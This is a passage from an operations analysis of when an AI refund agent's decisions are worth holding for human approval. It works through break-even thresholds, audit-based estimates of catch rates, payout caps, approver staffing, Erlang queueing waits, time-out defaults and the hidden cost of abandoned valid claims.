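If the goods come back, the firm can recover part of the refund. Suppose the agent refunds a $100 jacket after the return window has closed, and the jacket arrives in good condition. The firm can resell it instead of buying another for $60. But Appriss Retail puts the average cost of processing a return at 30% of the item's value, which would be $30 here. The firm recovers a net $30, so v is 0.7. If the jacket is out of season and nobody wants it, v is 1 or slightly more.

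The loss share of a wrong refund therefore depends on its cause. If all of the invented firm's policy errors were like the jacket and it recovered nothing from fraud or manipulation, its average v would be 0.925 and its break-even amount would be about $270.

The loss from a wrong refund includes any cost that arises only because the agent granted it, such as an $8 return label. Since the label costs the same whatever the size of the refund, the firm should add it as a flat amount instead of folding it into v. The label would lower the invented firm's break-even amount from $250 to $242. If the payment processor keeps its fee from the original sale, that fee is not part of the loss, because the firm would have paid it even if it had refused the refund.

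Refusing a wrong refund doesn't always save the money, either, because the customer can ask the bank to reverse the payment. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey estimated that each dispute over customer misuse costs $82 to resolve. Suppose one in five refused customers files a dispute and the firm loses half of these disputes. Refusing a wrong $250 refund then saves about $209 on average, and the break-even amount rises to $296.

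Concessions usually cost less than their face value. Suppose a firm issues a $100 store credit, customers redeem 70% of credits, and goods cost the firm 60% of their selling price. The expected cost is 70% × 60% × $100, or $42, so v, the expected cost per dollar of face value, is 0.42. If the firm's refund threshold is $250, the break-even face value for credits is $250 / 0.42, or about $595. Applying the $250 threshold to credits would hold many for approval that are not worth checking.

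That calculation assumes that the credit pays for something the customer would not otherwise have bought. If the customer would have bought it anyway, the firm loses the full face value of each redeemed credit, so v is 0.7 and the break-even face value is $357. The redemption rate may also be too low for wrongly granted credits, because a customer who invented a complaint to get a credit will probably spend it, while one who received it unasked may forget it. If customers redeem every wrongly granted credit, v is 0.6 and the break-even face value is $417.

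A free replacement works much the same way, but nearly all customers accept it. Sending a second $140 lamp costs the firm $84 plus shipping.

### Measuring the catch rate

The share of all requests that approvers refuse is little use by itself for estimating the catch rate, s. With T at $200, the invented firm's approvers see 500 refunds a month, of which 20 are wrong. They refuse 10 of the wrong ones and, at a 1% false-refusal rate, about 5 valid ones, so their refusal rate is 3% and their catch rate is 50%. Approvers who refused 15 refunds at random would have the same refusal rate but a catch rate of 3%. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, merchants decline 18% of manually screened orders. That figure has the same limitation, because some of the declined orders are legitimate.

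One way to measure s is to have a more experienced person judge a sample of decided refunds again, both accepted and refused, without seeing the first decision. This reviewer should have more time and better evidence, such as the warehouse's inspection notes. If the second review of those 500 refunds finds 20 wrong ones and the approvers had refused 10 of them, the estimate of s is 50%. With only 20 wrong refunds, though, the true rate could be from about 30% to 70%, and the break-even amount from $179 to $417. The firm needs several months of reviews to narrow these ranges.

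A second review can also repeat the first one's mistakes. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an audit of old tau-bench logs against several policies, including a $100 limit on charges and refunds. The program that first labelled the logs had matched some completed actions to the wrong results. An independent program, written from the same policy text, raised the count of spending violations from 64 to 79. Both checks were automated, but a human reviewer who reads the same faulty order screen as the approver will miss the same wrong refunds.

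Planted test cases give a faster estimate of the share of wrong refunds that approvers catch. The firm adds refund requests it knows are wrong to the queue, blocks payment on them in case someone accepts one, and counts how many the approvers refuse. If they refuse 50 of 100 planted cases, the plausible range for that share narrows to about 40% to 60%.

If the planted cases are all crude fakes, the estimate of s will be too high. They should resemble the wrong refunds the firm actually gets, including requests that look valid but break an obscure rule. Planting too many may also make approvers unusually suspicious. The firm should spread the planted cases over busy and quiet days, because catch rates can fall when the queue is long.

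### Refunds that nobody checks

Above T, the firm can measure p × s directly instead of estimating p and s separately, because the break-even formula uses only their product. That product is the share of checked refunds that approvers rightly refuse. If approvers refuse 15 of 500 refunds and a second review confirms that 10 of those refusals were right, p × s is 2%. The formula gives the same result whether 4% of refunds are wrong and approvers catch half of them, or 2.5% are wrong and approvers catch 80%.

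The firm has no such count for refunds below T. With T at $200, the invented firm's agent pays 9,500 refunds a month that no approver sees. Customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses them, but few will report receiving too much. The firm therefore hears mostly about wrong refusals, which add nothing to its losses from wrong refunds. These complaints are little help in deciding whether to lower T, which makes sense only if p is high among the refunds just below it.

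Merchant surveys have the same gap. Members of the Merchant Risk Council reported 5.2 types of fraud attack in the past year, compared with 3.8 at other large companies. The council suggests that its members face more fraud but may also be better at detecting it. Across all merchants, both reported fraud and fraud monitoring fell, and the council could not tell whether fraud had declined or merchants were detecting less of it.

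Using the rate from the queue isn't safe either, since people who ask for $600 may differ from people who ask for $60. Old tickets only partly fill the gap. Kira's test replays closed refund tickets and compares the agent's decisions with those human staff made at the time, so it counts refunding a false claim as correct if the claim fooled the staff.

The firm can estimate p by auditing a random sample of the refunds below T. It can do this after paying, so no customer waits, and after a few weeks it may also have the returned parcel or the carrier's reply. If the invented firm audits 400 refunds and finds 16 wrong, its estimate of p is 4%, with a plausible range of about 2.5% to 6.4%. At a 50% catch rate, that range puts the break-even amount between $156 and $400. Even if an audit of 100 refunds finds no errors, the true rate could still be 3%.

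The sample should include extra refunds from just below T, because the decision to move the threshold depends on them. Even a careful audit will miss some wrong refunds, especially damage claims with a convincing photo and no returned item, so the firm should treat its estimate of p for those claims as a minimum.

### One fault repeated thousands of times

Averages work well for mistakes that happen independently, but software can make the same mistake in every conversation. Suppose an error in a policy update causes the invented firm's agent to refund the $12 delivery charge to all 3,000 customers who ask where their parcel is during a weekend of snow delays. The firm would lose $36,000 that weekend, compared with about $23,800 in a whole month from ordinary wrong refunds (4% of $595,500).

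If this happens once every two years, it costs an average of $1,500 a month, or 15 cents per refund. Including that cost would raise p from 4% to about 4.25% and lower the break-even amount from $250 to $235. The new threshold would stop none of the 3,000 refunds. To stop them, T would have to be below $12, and most of the firm's refunds would then wait in the queue at $5 a check.

A cap on total payouts handles this much better. The firm normally refunds about $19,850 a day. If the agent had to stop at $30,000, it would reach the cap late on the first day, after roughly $14,000 in mistaken refunds. A separate cap of $600 a day on delivery charges would stop it after 50 refunds.

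Rabanser and colleagues make a similar separation when they score agents. They measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are, but they leave the result out of their overall reliability score. They exclude it because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Fraudsters also repeat small claims. The man with the durian photos needed more than 100 orders to reach 16,000 yuan, and a limit on each customer's total refunds might have stopped him early. But banned customers can open new accounts, as the lawyer told Xiao, and some fraudsters work in groups. NRF (2026), citing Happy Returns' internal data, reports that nearly one in five fraudulent orders comes from an organized network. Caps by product or refund reason can catch a group that spreads its claims over many accounts.

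The firm will probably have to keep these totals itself. AWS's Dogwood rules don't cover a fault like the delivery-charge error, which spreads across thousands of sessions, and Stripe's rate condition counts a $12 refund the same as a $150 refund.

A cap misses small, steady losses. If the delivery-charge error affected only 20 customers a day, it would add $240 to a daily total of almost $20,000, and the firm would have to find it through random audits. A cap that is too tight also stops valid refunds on busy days. In the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns survey, 82% of shoppers said they were most likely to return an unwanted holiday gift within a month of receiving it, so a cap based on November's refunds could stop the agent from issuing refunds in January. Reaching a cap should trigger an alert to someone who can review recent refunds and either raise the cap or keep payments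 paused while the firm fixes the fault.

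## Approver labor and queue delay

The base case sets the review cost, c, at $3, because an approver costs the firm $36 an hour and spends five minutes on each decision. That figure holds only if the approver has other useful work between reviews.

### Wages, benefits and minutes

The median US customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, and the median in retail was $17.96, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Supervisors cost more, with a median of $33.41 an hour for first-line supervisors of office and administrative staff (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

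Employers also pay for leave, insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) adds these to wages for each hour worked. Private-sector office and administrative staff cost $36.42 an hour in March 2026, and wages made up 68.7% of that. In retail, the same group cost $28.60, with wages at 73.7%. Dividing a wage by the matching share gives a rough hourly cost, which the table uses with the base case's other figures.

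| Approver | Wage | Hourly cost | Five minutes | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail representative | $17.96 | $24.37 | $2.03 | $202 |
| Representative, all industries | $21.53 | $31.34 | $2.61 | $231 |
| Invented firm's approver | Not specified | $36.00 | $3.00 | $250 |
| Office supervisor | $33.41 | $48.63 | $4.05 | $303 |

The invented firm's $36 an hour is about what a well-paid representative costs. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* lists the 75th-percentile wage as $24.89 an hour, or roughly $36 with benefits. None of these figures includes the cost of the approver's software, desk or manager.

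Review time can affect the break-even amount more than the wage does. A two-minute review costs $1.20 and the break-even amount is $160, while a 15-minute review costs $9 and the break-even amount is $550. Wage statistics don't show how long a review takes, so the five-minute figure is an assumption. A firm should time its own approvers from opening one request to opening the next, so that the figure includes reading the agent's reasons, enlarging the photo and typing a note.

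Faster reviews are not always cheaper, because hurried approvers miss more. If the firm cut reviews to two minutes and the catch rate fell from 50% to 25%, the break-even amount would rise to $320.

### Dedicated and shared approvers

Suppose the firm employs two approvers who have no other duties and keeps the queue open for 200 hours a month. It pays them $14,400 a month however many requests arrive. If the approval threshold T is $100, they make 1,400 reviews at $10.29 each, and if T is $50, they make 3,000 at $4.80 each. The labor cost per review is the $3 paid for the time it takes, divided by utilization, which is the share of the approvers' paid hours spent on reviews. At T = $100, reviews fill 117 of the 400 paid hours, or 29%.

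Using the $10.29 in the break-even formula would be circular, because that figure depends on T. The formula would return $614, the firm would raise T, and the approvers would have even fewer decisions to make, which would raise the cost of each one. At T = $500, they would make 100 decisions a month at $144 each.

The firm should instead compare the approvers' whole wage bill with the losses they prevent. Refunds above $100 total $326,000 a month, and checks prevent 2% of that, or $6,520. Lowering T to $50 raises the prevented losses to $8,760. Both amounts are well below the $14,400 wage bill, so two dedicated approvers would lose this firm money at any threshold from $50 to $100.

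If approvers are already on the payroll and sitting idle, an extra review adds nothing to the wage bill, so the labor cost c is zero. The $2 delay cost alone gives a break-even amount of $100, which is still too high to justify holding the firm's $70 refunds.

Shared approvers make more sense here. With T at $200, reviews take about 42 hours a month and cost $1,500 in labor. The firm could assign the reviews to people who otherwise answer customers' emails. Call centers have long mixed urgent and less urgent work this way, a practice known as "call blending", which Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum cover in their review of call-center research.

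Approvers who also do other work need time after each review to return to what they were doing, such as writing an email. If that takes two minutes, a review costs $4.20 in total and the break-even amount is $310.

### How long a request waits

Two approvers who each take five minutes per request can handle 24 requests an hour. Customers still wait when only 15 arrive in an hour, because three may come in the same minute and none in the next ten. *Queueing Models of Call Centers* (Koole and Mandelbaum, 2002) describes queueing models as standard tools for managing call centers, and the same models work for an approval queue.

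The usual one is Erlang C. It assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average rate, that several approvers share one queue, that review times vary randomly (most are short and a few are long), and that nobody gives up. Let λ be the number of requests arriving per hour, μ the number one approver can review per hour, and n the number of approvers. Then

mean wait = P(wait) / (nμ − λ)

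Here P(wait) is the probability that a new request finds every approver busy, and nμ − λ is the spare capacity per hour. To find P(wait), let L = λ/μ, which is the average number of approvers the work would keep busy, and let u = L/n, which is utilization. Then

P(wait) = X / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X), where X = (Lⁿ/n!) / (1 − u)

For two approvers, P(wait) is 2u² / (1 + u). At T = $50, the firm gets 15 requests an hour, so u is 15/24, or 62.5%, and P(wait) is 48%. Dividing 0.48 by the spare capacity of 9 requests an hour gives an average wait of 0.053 hours, or 3.2 minutes.

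| T | Requests an hour | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Dedicated labor per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.5 | 10% | 2% | 3 seconds | $28.80 |
| $100 | 7 | 29% | 13% | 28 seconds | $10.29 |
| $50 | 15 | 62.5% | 48% | 3.2 minutes | $4.80 |
| $25 | 27.5 | Over 100% | Nearly certain | Grows without limit | $3.00 |

Lowering T from $100 to $50 roughly doubles the arrivals and multiplies the mean wait by seven. Labor cost per review, shown in the last column, falls as the wait grows and is lowest when the queue breaks down. At T = $50, about half the customers don't wait at all, and the rest wait nearly seven minutes on average. The approver then needs another five minutes to decide.

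Larger firms get more reviews from each approver. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) describes a staffing rule that covers the average load plus a safety margin proportional to the square root of that load. At T = $50, the invented firm has enough work for 1.25 approvers and employs two. A firm with ten times the volume has enough work for 12.5. With 15 dedicated approvers, its mean wait would be 48 seconds and their labor would cost $3.60 a review.

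### When requests outrun approvers

At a $25 threshold, 27.5 requests arrive each hour and the two approvers can review 24. The backlog grows by 3.5 requests an hour, reaching 28 by the end of an eight-hour day and 700 by the end of the month. A customer who joined the queue then would wait 29 working hours. A third approver would cut the mean wait to about four minutes and cost another $7,200 a month.

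A threshold that works well the rest of the year can also create a backlog during the holidays. If volume doubles while T stays at $50, 30 requests arrive each hour. After 100 working hours, or about two weeks, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than three working days to reach an approver. Once volume returns to normal, the approvers can clear only nine backlogged requests an hour, so they need 67 working hours to catch up.

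If the firm raised T to $100, the same two approvers could handle the holidays with a mean wait of 2.6 minutes. If it instead kept T at $50 and added a third approver, the mean wait would be seven minutes. The firm would have to make either change before the rush, but it could also raise T as the backlog grows and lower it as the backlog shrinks.

The flat $2 delay cost in the base case becomes unrealistic well before the queue becomes unstable. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of agents that pass some tasks to human experts, separates the fixed labor cost of a review from a congestion cost that builds up while tasks are in the system. It assumes that the congestion cost rises at least in proportion to the number of tasks in the system.

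### What Erlang C leaves out

The waits in the table apply only if every request arrives while the approvers are at work. If the 200 hours are roughly nine to five, Monday to Saturday, and requests arrive evenly around the clock, 71% arrive when the office is closed. Averaged over all requests, customers wait 8.6 hours just for it to open.

Refund requests that need human approval also wait in a queue. At a threshold of T = $50, about 66 requests would be waiting on an ordinary morning, and the approvers would need more than three hours to clear them. After the Sunday closure, 164 would be waiting, and clearing them would take all of Monday.

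Closed hours therefore add far more to the wait than the three minutes of queueing that Erlang C predicts. Raising T from $50 to $200 would cut the number of customers who wait for opening time from about 2,140 a month to about 360. Keeping one approver on duty around the clock would cost $26,280 a month and reduce the mean wait at T = $50 to under three minutes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some call centers are open 24 hours a day.

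Shared approvers may check the queue only now and then, which adds another delay that the model leaves out. If they open it once an hour, a request waits half an hour on average before anyone sees it, even at T = $200, where Erlang C predicts three seconds. Reviewing in batches does mean the approver switches tasks less often. A firm that does this should estimate the wait from the interval between batches instead of the formula.

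Review times can also vary more than Erlang C assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard single-server formula in which the mean wait depends on both the average task time and how much task times vary. With one approver and T at $100, Erlang C gives a mean wait of seven minutes. Suppose 19 reviews in 20 take three minutes and the other takes 43, perhaps because the approver has to call the warehouse. The average review still takes five minutes, but the mean wait doubles to 14. Moving the slow cases to a separate queue would help.

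Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison compared Erlang C with a simulation that relaxed many of its assumptions, and found that the model could be significantly wrong (*Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*). One assumption they questioned, that nobody leaves the queue before being served, may suit refunds better than phone calls. A customer who closes a refund chat in frustration usually leaves the request behind, and an approver still has to decide it. For phone queues, Robbins's *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers* also tests Erlang A, a variant that allows for callers hanging up.

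### Busy approvers check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also model what a busy reviewer does. Each extra minute of checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, so the early minutes catch the most errors. Each minute also holds up everyone further back. The best review length is

(1/κ) × ln(κ × expected loss / cost of a minute)

where κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. If five minutes catches half of wrong refunds and unlimited time would catch all of them, κ is about 0.14. The expected loss on a $250 refund is $10 and an approver's minute costs 60 cents, so the best review lasts about six minutes. An $800 refund deserves about 14.

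Suppose a queue forms, and the delay to other customers doubles the cost of a minute of review to $1.20. The best review time for the $250 refund falls to about one minute, and the catch rate falls from 57% to 13%. The size of this drop depends heavily on the assumed curve, and Bartolucci and Vivo offer a model but no measurements of real reviewers. Still, an approver with 60 people waiting has a reason to decide faster. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky cases become more common and utilization rises only from 50% to 62%, but the error risk needed for a reviewer to check a case rises from 11% to 33%.

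*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes protecting reviewers by capping their total review time in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, regardless of how much arrives. The cap keeps reviewers from rushing but doesn't shrink the backlog, so *Flow-by-Flow* says the institution also has to regulate how much enters the queue. In a refund system, the threshold T controls that inflow.

### Setting the threshold and the staffing together

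*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which presents a framework for turning legal and company rules into checks that run while an AI agent works, makes this link a design requirement. Besanson uses Erlang C to argue that a firm can't choose an approval rule without considering its staffing, because the rule determines how many requests arrive. As approvers' utilization approaches 100%, the wait grows much faster than the workload.

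SARC also requires every approval rule to state a time limit, based on how long the firm can undo the action before costs mount. If the expected wait is longer than that, Besanson considers the human check ineffective, even though a person is nominally in the loop. The firm must then add staff, change the rule, block the action or have the software refuse any request that nobody answers in time.

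One suggested change is to "tighten" the rule so that it requires approval earlier. That would lengthen a refund queue because, by Besanson's own account, a tighter rule sends more work to the approvers. A firm whose refunds wait too long for approval needs to raise the threshold, T.

Besanson also suggests making the agent better at anticipating the rules, so that it proposes fewer actions that need human approval. When a queue is saturated, halving the arrivals can shorten waits more than hiring. For the invented firm at T = $25, halving the arrivals would bring the mean wait down to 2.4 minutes, whereas adding a third approver would bring it down to about four. But the firm's queue already holds only refunds that the agent would grant, so the obvious way to halve the arrivals is to raise T to $50.

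SARC's argument about staffing follows from the queueing formula and doesn't need experimental support. Its other claims are based on a synthetic purchasing task, so they are weaker evidence about how a refund desk would perform.

### When nobody answers in time

In Besanson's worked example, an agent places purchase orders. Orders of €50,000 or more wait up to 600 seconds for a manager's approval, and the software refuses them if no manager answers. Besanson rejects letting unanswered orders through because the approval rule would then stop working whenever the approvers were busy.

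Refusing requests that time out is a worse default for refunds than for purchases. A firm that refuses a purchase keeps its money and can order again tomorrow, but 96% of the requests in the refund queue come from customers the firm owes. With a ten-minute limit and T at $50, the software would refuse about 4% of requests, or 130 a month, and about 124 of those would be valid. At the earlier figure of $50 per valid refund refused, these time-outs would cost about $6,200 a month. At T = $100, about eight requests a month would time out. Both counts assume that the clock stops when the office closes. If it kept running, the software would refuse nearly everyone who wrote in at night.

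The firm can also pay the refund when time runs out, or extend the wait until an approver is free. The table gives the expected cost of each choice per refund. Extending costs $3 for the review plus the losses that approvers miss. The last column leaves out the cost of the extra waiting.

| Refund | Refuse | Pay | Extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | $48 | $5.60 | $5.80 |
| $800 | $48 | $32 | $19 |
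| $2,000 | $48 | $80 | $43 |

For the lamp, paying is cheapest even if the extra wait costs nothing. For the $800 refund, extending is cheaper than paying as long as the extra wait costs less than $13. If the extra wait costs $5, the firm should pay refunds of up to $400 and extend the larger ones.

Refusing a refund because no approver is available looks competitive only at about $2,000, and only because the cost of refusing any valid refund is set at $50 in the table. Refusing a valid $2,000 refund would probably cost the firm much more than $50. For refunds that large, it would be better to extend the wait, alert a second approver and tell the customer when to expect an answer.

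Paying on a time-out carries the risk Besanson describes. If dishonest customers learn that the firm pays any $300 claim after ten minutes of silence, they will file when the queue is longest. If 20% of timed-out requests are wrong instead of 4%, paying a $300 claim costs $60 on average, while extending costs $33 plus the wait. The firm should audit the refunds it pays on time-outs separately, and stop paying them automatically if their wrong-refund rate rises.

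## What waiting costs: abandonment, repeat contacts and lost customers

The base case assumes a delay cost, d, of $2 for each customer who waits for an approver. This single figure has to cover very different waits. A customer in a live chat waits for minutes and may close the window before anyone decides. A customer whose refund is pending overnight or over a weekend may write again, ask the bank to reverse the charge or stop buying from the firm. Researchers have measured in detail how long people stay in queues, mostly telephone queues. They know less about how a pending refund affects later sales, which probably matters more to a shop.

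### Adding patience to the queue

Erlang A adds patience to Erlang C, the model behind the waits in the previous section. Each customer arrives with a random amount of patience, averaging 1/θ, and leaves if the wait outlasts it. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, explain what this does to the queue. If n agents each serve μ customers an hour and j customers are in the system, with j greater than n, people leave at a rate of

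nμ + (j − n)θ

The first term counts customers who finish being served, and the second counts those who give up. People abandon the queue faster as it grows, so its length levels off no matter how many customers arrive.

In one of their examples, 50 agents take a total of 48 calls a minute, and the average call lasts a minute. Erlang C predicts a mean wait of 20.8 seconds. If callers' patience averages two minutes, 3.1% hang up and the mean wait falls to 3.7 seconds. Cutting arrivals evenly by 3.1% instead would reduce the mean wait only from 20.8 to 8.8 seconds. Hang-ups reduce it more because they happen mostly when the queue is long.

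In the model, the share of customers who abandon equals θ times the mean wait, so dividing the mean wait by that share gives an estimate of average patience. Technion's *Stochastic Markovian Service Station in Steady State*, a set of lecture slides, describes three days at a long-distance phone company's call center. The mean waits were 72, 217 and 376 seconds, and agents answered 81%, 53% and 24% of calls. If those means include the callers who hung up, average patience was about 6.3, 7.7 and 8.2 minutes, a fairly small change given that the mean wait grew fivefold.

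### How long people stay

On November 24, 2008, an equipment fault stopped agents at an Israeli bank from taking any calls, and the callers didn't know. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2013), in *Data-Stories about (Im)Patient Customers in Tele-Queues*, used that day to measure patience directly, since every caller eventually hung up. The 11,894 callers waited five minutes on average. About 8% hung up within seconds, while some waited nearly half an hour. Based on data from other call centers, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn put typical average patience at 5 to 20 minutes.

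People wait much longer in text chats, where they can do something else while they wait. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, estimated an average patience of 81 minutes at a US telecommunications company. Customers there could type while they queued, and those who did were 2.83 times as patient as those who didn't. Customers chose whether to type, so part of the gap may exist because patient people are more likely to do so. Still, a refund agent loses nothing by asking for the photo and order details while the customer waits for approval.

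Messages about the wait can backfire. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) examined a year of calls to another Israeli bank, where about 20% of callers who asked for a person hung up before reaching one. Hang-ups peaked a few seconds into the wait, when a "please wait" message played, and again at about 60 seconds, when it was repeated. An agent that posts "still waiting for approval" every minute may also prompt customers to give up.

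The table applies two of these averages to the invented firm's two dedicated approvers. It shows the share of customers who, during opening hours, would leave before an approver opened their request.

| T | Average patience of 5 minutes | Average patience of 81 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $100 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| $50 | 27% | 3.7% |

These shares are based on Erlang C's waits, because requests stay in the queue when customers leave. Erlang A would be misleading here because it assumes the software deletes a request when the customer leaves. At T = $25, where requests arrive faster than approvers can handle them, Erlang A predicts a tolerable mean wait of 14 minutes, with 17% of customers giving up, if average patience is 81 minutes.

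A customer who leaves the chat need not do the firm much harm, because the firm can refund the card without the customer present and send an email afterward. The agent should therefore tell customers that they can close the window, and the software should keep the request open when they do.

### Refund speed and later purchases

The best evidence from real purchases comes from *The customer consequences of returns in online retailing* (Griffis, Rao and colleagues, 2012). According to strategy+business' *For Online Retailers, Many Happy Returns*, the researchers followed almost 200 customers of an Asian online shop who had returned a book, CD or similar item around Christmas 2009. They compared each customer's orders in the year before the return with those in the year after, and used 250 customers who had returned nothing as a control group. Customers who had returned something went on to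 order more often and choose more expensive items. Their buying grew more when the shop processed the return and issued the refund faster.

The shop didn't delay refunds at random, though. A return that took longer may have been damaged or in dispute, and that customer might have stopped buying even with a quick refund. The study controlled for the customer's history and the item's value, but this removes only some of that doubt.

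Experiments avoid this problem, but the ones on refund speed measured what people said they would do. Ariyh's *Give refunds instantly* summarizes two online experiments from 2022 in which people imagined returning a coat. An instant refund raised their intention to buy again by 12.2% compared with the usual wait of 7 to 14 days. The researchers did not measure fraud, so the experiments can't show whether instant refunds would pay for themselves.

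None of these studies measured what happens when a firm holds a refund for a person's approval. The experiments compared a wait of one or two weeks with no wait, while an approval might add eight minutes or a night. Customers may not notice eight minutes, but they may mind a short wait more if the agent has just told them their claim looks valid.

The reason for the refund probably matters too. Liu and Shang, in *Who Is to Blame?*, found that clothing customers bought less after a return they blamed on the seller and more after one they blamed on themselves. The customer with the cracked lamp has reason to blame the seller, so the firm may already be close to losing their next purchase before any delay. A customer who ordered the wrong shade may be more forgiving.

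A firm can also make a delay worse by promising too much. *Sooner or Later?*, a study of delivery estimates in online retail, found that promising faster delivery than the retailer achieved raised sales but reduced customer retention. A refund agent makes a similar mistake if it says "a few minutes" on a Saturday night when the approvers return on Monday. Griffis and colleagues suggest that telling customers the shop has approved their refund could help, since card companies and banks often take days to deliver the money.

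### Building the delay cost

The invented firm's $2 has two parts:

d = chance of a repeat contact × its cost + chance of losing the customer × the customer's value

Suppose waiting adds a 20% chance that the customer writes or calls again, which costs $5 of staff time, and a 0.5% chance that the firm loses a customer worth $200. Each has an expected cost of $1, so d is $2. Both percentages are illustrative and count only what the wait causes, so they exclude a customer who would have left over the cracked lamp anyway. The $200 is future profit, which is much smaller than future sales.

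| Change to the delay cost | d | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $250 |
| The AI agent answers repeat contacts for $0.50 each | $1.10 | $205 |
| The chance of losing the customer rises to 2% | $5.00 | $400 |
| The customer is worth $1,000 | $6.00 | $450 |
| After a weekend, 60% write again and the firm loses 2% | $7.00 | $500 |

Raising the chance of losing a customer from 0.5% to 2% adds $150 to the break-even amount. Few managers would notice the difference, which is three more lost customers in every 200.

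Finding the chance of losing a customer at which a check stops being worthwhile can be easier than estimating the actual chance. Checking an $800 refund prevents $16 of expected loss. After subtracting $3 for the review and $1 for repeat contacts, $12 remains, which equals the expected loss from a 6% chance of losing a customer worth $200. For a $300 refund, only $2 remains, so a 1% chance cancels the benefit of the check. A firm that knows almost nothing about how many customers it loses can still be fairly confident about checking the $800 refund.

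Repeat contacts can create work beyond answering them. Castellanos and colleagues describe customers who give up on a chat and phone instead, so that an agent works on a problem someone else has already solved. In an approval queue, a second message could also create a second request. If 20% of requests at T = $50 produced a duplicate, arrivals would rise from 15 to 18 an hour and the mean wait would double, from 3.2 to 6.4 minutes. To prevent this, the software should attach the new message to the existing request.

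Some customers who are kept waiting dispute the charge with their bank. If a dispute over a slow but valid refund costs about as much as the Merchant Risk Council's $82 figure for customer misuse, and the wait causes one in 200 customers to file one, d rises by $0.41 and the break-even amount rises by about $20. The firm could also pay twice if the bank reverses the charge and an approver then accepts the refund, so the approver's screen should show any open dispute.

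The firm can measure d with its own customers. For refunds above T, it would pay a random half immediately, hold the rest for approval and then compare the two groups' repeat contacts and later purchases. At T = $50, the test would let through about $4,380 more in wrong refunds each month but save $4,500 in review labor, so its net cost would be roughly zero.

A test would show a difference in repeat contacts within weeks, but a difference in lost customers is much harder to detect. Suppose 40% of customers normally buy again within six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 38%, the firm needs about 18,600 customers in the test, or six months of requests at T = $50. Detecting a drop of half a percentage point would take about 300,000 customers and more than eight years. A firm this size could find out whether waiting drives away 2% of its customers, but it couldn't confirm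 the 0.5% in the base case.

### When an abandoned claim looks like a saving

If the customer with the cracked lamp gives up after two days without a reply, the firm keeps the $140. Its accounts show one fewer refund, just as they would if an approver had turned away a fraudster.

At T = $50, approvers review $438,000 of refunds a month and prevent about $8,760 in losses. Suppose the process is slow enough that 5% of customers with valid claims give up, perhaps because the software closes their requests when they stop replying. The firm then keeps about $21,000 a month that it owes to 144 customers. A manager who measures savings as refunds requested minus refunds paid would see nearly $30,000, 70% of it from customers with valid claims. If the queue slowed further and 10% gave up, the apparent savings would rise by another $21,000.

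Counting abandoned valid claims as prevented losses also distorts the threshold. It adds an apparent 4.8 cents to the real benefit of two cents per dollar checked. This lowers the break-even amount from $250 to about $74, so the firm sends more refunds to a queue that is already too slow. If the firm instead assigns each abandoned valid claim the earlier $50 cost of an approver refusing a valid refund, d rises by $2.40 and the break-even amount rises to $370.

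Mail-in rebates work similarly. The seller advertises the discounted price but keeps the full price from every buyer who never sends in the form. Public benefit programs have the same problem. When complicated paperwork reduces the number of recipients, the lower spending doesn't show whether the agency stopped fraud or deterred people who qualified.

Some call center measures are known to hide people who leave. Castellanos and colleagues found that 71.3% of the customers who gave up at the telecommunications company did so silently, leaving the chat open. As far as the researchers know, all companies count such customers as served, which makes their service look better than it is. *Closing the Service* (2026) says that silent departures often exceed 20% of customers, but that figure may be too high. Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations looked like silent departures, but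 at the company whose messages the researchers classified, nearly half of the customers who seemed to have left silently had received an answer and hadn't replied.

Some call centers report the average wait only for callers they eventually serve. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out in their 2005 paper that the best way to improve this number is to answer the newest caller first, leaving those who have waited longest to hang up. An approval team judged on the average age of the requests it decides could improve its average the same way, by deciding the newest requests first.

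Staff can also shorten the queue at the customer's expense. At the bank that Brown and colleagues studied, 7% of calls in the first ten months of 1999 lasted under ten seconds, mainly because agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. After managers stepped in, the share fell to 2%. Brown and colleagues say this behavior often comes from incentives that reward short calls or high call counts. Similarly, an approver paid per decision could ask for one more photo and let the refund request lapse.

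Delay is useful for discouraging fraud if dishonest customers give up sooner than honest ones. But a person claiming $140 for a lamp that arrived intact has as much to gain from waiting as one whose lamp is broken, and may be more used to the process. Brown and colleagues found that callers trading stocks would wait longer than those with routine business, perhaps because their need was more urgent. Someone who files fraudulent claims for a living might be patient for a similar reason. A firm that believes its delays screen out fraud can investigate a sample of abandoned claims and count how many were valid.

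The firm should record a dropped claim as money it may owe until someone has checked it, and should pay the claim if it is valid. At the invented firm, customers drop about 150 requests a month, so reviewing them all at $3 each would cost about $450 a month.

### Refund deadlines

The law limits how long a firm can hold some refunds. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, a customer who cancels an online purchase within the withdrawal period is due a refund within 14 days of telling the seller, though the seller can hold the money until the goods arrive or the customer proves they have been sent. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives a trader 14 days to refund faulty goods after agreeing that the customer is entitled to the money. In the United States, Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit, gives a merchant seven business days after accepting a return to send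 the credit to the card issuer.

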